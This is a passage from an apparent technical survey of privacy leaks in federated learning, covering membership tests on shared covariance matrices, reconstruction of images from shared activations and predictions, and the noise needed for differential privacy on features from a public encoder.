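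Membership leaks for much larger classes. A covariance matrix computed from m features has at most m − 1 directions with nonzero variance, and each of those features differs from the mean only along those directions. Suppose each feature has 512 numbers and a hospital has 100 scans of one class. The server supplied the feature extractor, so it can compute the feature of a candidate scan and check whether its difference from the mean lies within the 99 directions. A scan from the hospital's set will pass this test, apart from rounding errors, while any other scan almost certainly will not. The test fails once the class has more images than the feature has numbers.

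Noise would stop this test from working, but a covariance matrix needs more noise than a mean does. The matrix for 512 numbers has 131,328 distinct entries, so for the same ε, the norm of the noise added to the whole matrix is about 16 times that of the noise added to the mean.

Few designers had tested their schemes for such leaks when FedFed appeared. Yang and colleagues compared ten schemes that share information other than model updates and listed attack tests for only two, CCVR and FedFed itself.

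### Activations and predictions

In split learning, clients send activations from the early layers of a network. These activations keep most of the picture, so Zhao and colleagues could rebuild photos from them almost intact.

Features from deeper layers are harder to turn back into images. *FedMP* (2025) tested this on medical images with an attacker who intercepts the features and the network that computed them, and who has similar images of their own. The attacker trains a decoder on pairs of features and images, then applies it to the intercepted features. Reconstructions were worse for features from later stages, where the paper describes the leakage as within a safe threshold.

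One of its measures was the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images rather than each reconstruction with its original. A decoder that returned blurry but correct pictures of each patient could score poorly, so this measure cannot establish that a level of leakage is safe.

In federated distillation, clients share predictions that contain only one number per class, yet these can reveal pictures as well as membership. In *Breaching FedMD* (2023), a malicious server uses a client's predictions on public images to estimate what the client's model would predict for private images, then feeds these estimates to a network trained to turn predictions back into pictures. The attack recovered private images on every dataset tested. Because so few numbers cannot describe a whole picture, much of the detail must come from what the inversion network has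 learned about such images. Sharing fewer values therefore limits what the client reveals but does not stop an attacker with good prior knowledge of the data.

### Noise on features from a public encoder

Clients could instead compute features with a network that someone else trained on public images. This network contains nothing about the clients' data. If each client sends only noised features, and sends them once, the server can train the classifier on them. There are then no model updates to protect, and a single privacy calculation covers the whole release.

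Sharing features instead of images helps because there are fewer numbers per image, but not enough to make an individual feature readable after noise is added. Suppose the client shortens each feature to length 1 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.2 to every number, which is enough for ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. For a feature with d numbers, the total length of the noise is about 1.2√d, compared with 1 for the feature itself.

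| Numbers shared per image | Length of the noise, for a feature of length 1 |
|---|---|
| 3,072 (a whole CIFAR-10 photo) | 67 |
| 512 | 27 |
| 64 | 10 |

Even when a feature has only 64 numbers, the noise vector is ten times as long as the feature vector, so it would be hard to train a network on such examples one by one.

A simple classifier can average much of the noise away. It computes the mean noised feature of each class, takes the dot product of a new image's feature with each mean, and picks the class with the highest result. Only the noise in the direction of the new image's feature affects the dot product. With n images per class, that noise has a standard deviation of 1.2/√n, regardless of the feature's dimension. For 5,000 images this is 0.017, which is small if the right class typically wins by 0.1 or more.

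One could average raw pixels in the same way, but a classifier this simple does badly on them because two photos of cats may have little in common pixel by pixel. The encoder helps mainly by placing images of the same class close together.

Maeng and colleagues used a similar design, training classifiers on noised features from a network's first layers, but they chose the noise to meet a limit on average reconstruction error rather than to satisfy differential privacy. The design also needs a public encoder that suits the private images, and a good fit is less certain for tissue samples than for photos of animals.

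This approach also needs many images per class across the federation. For a disease with 50 scans in total, the noise on each class total is 0.17, about as large as the differences the classifier has to detect.
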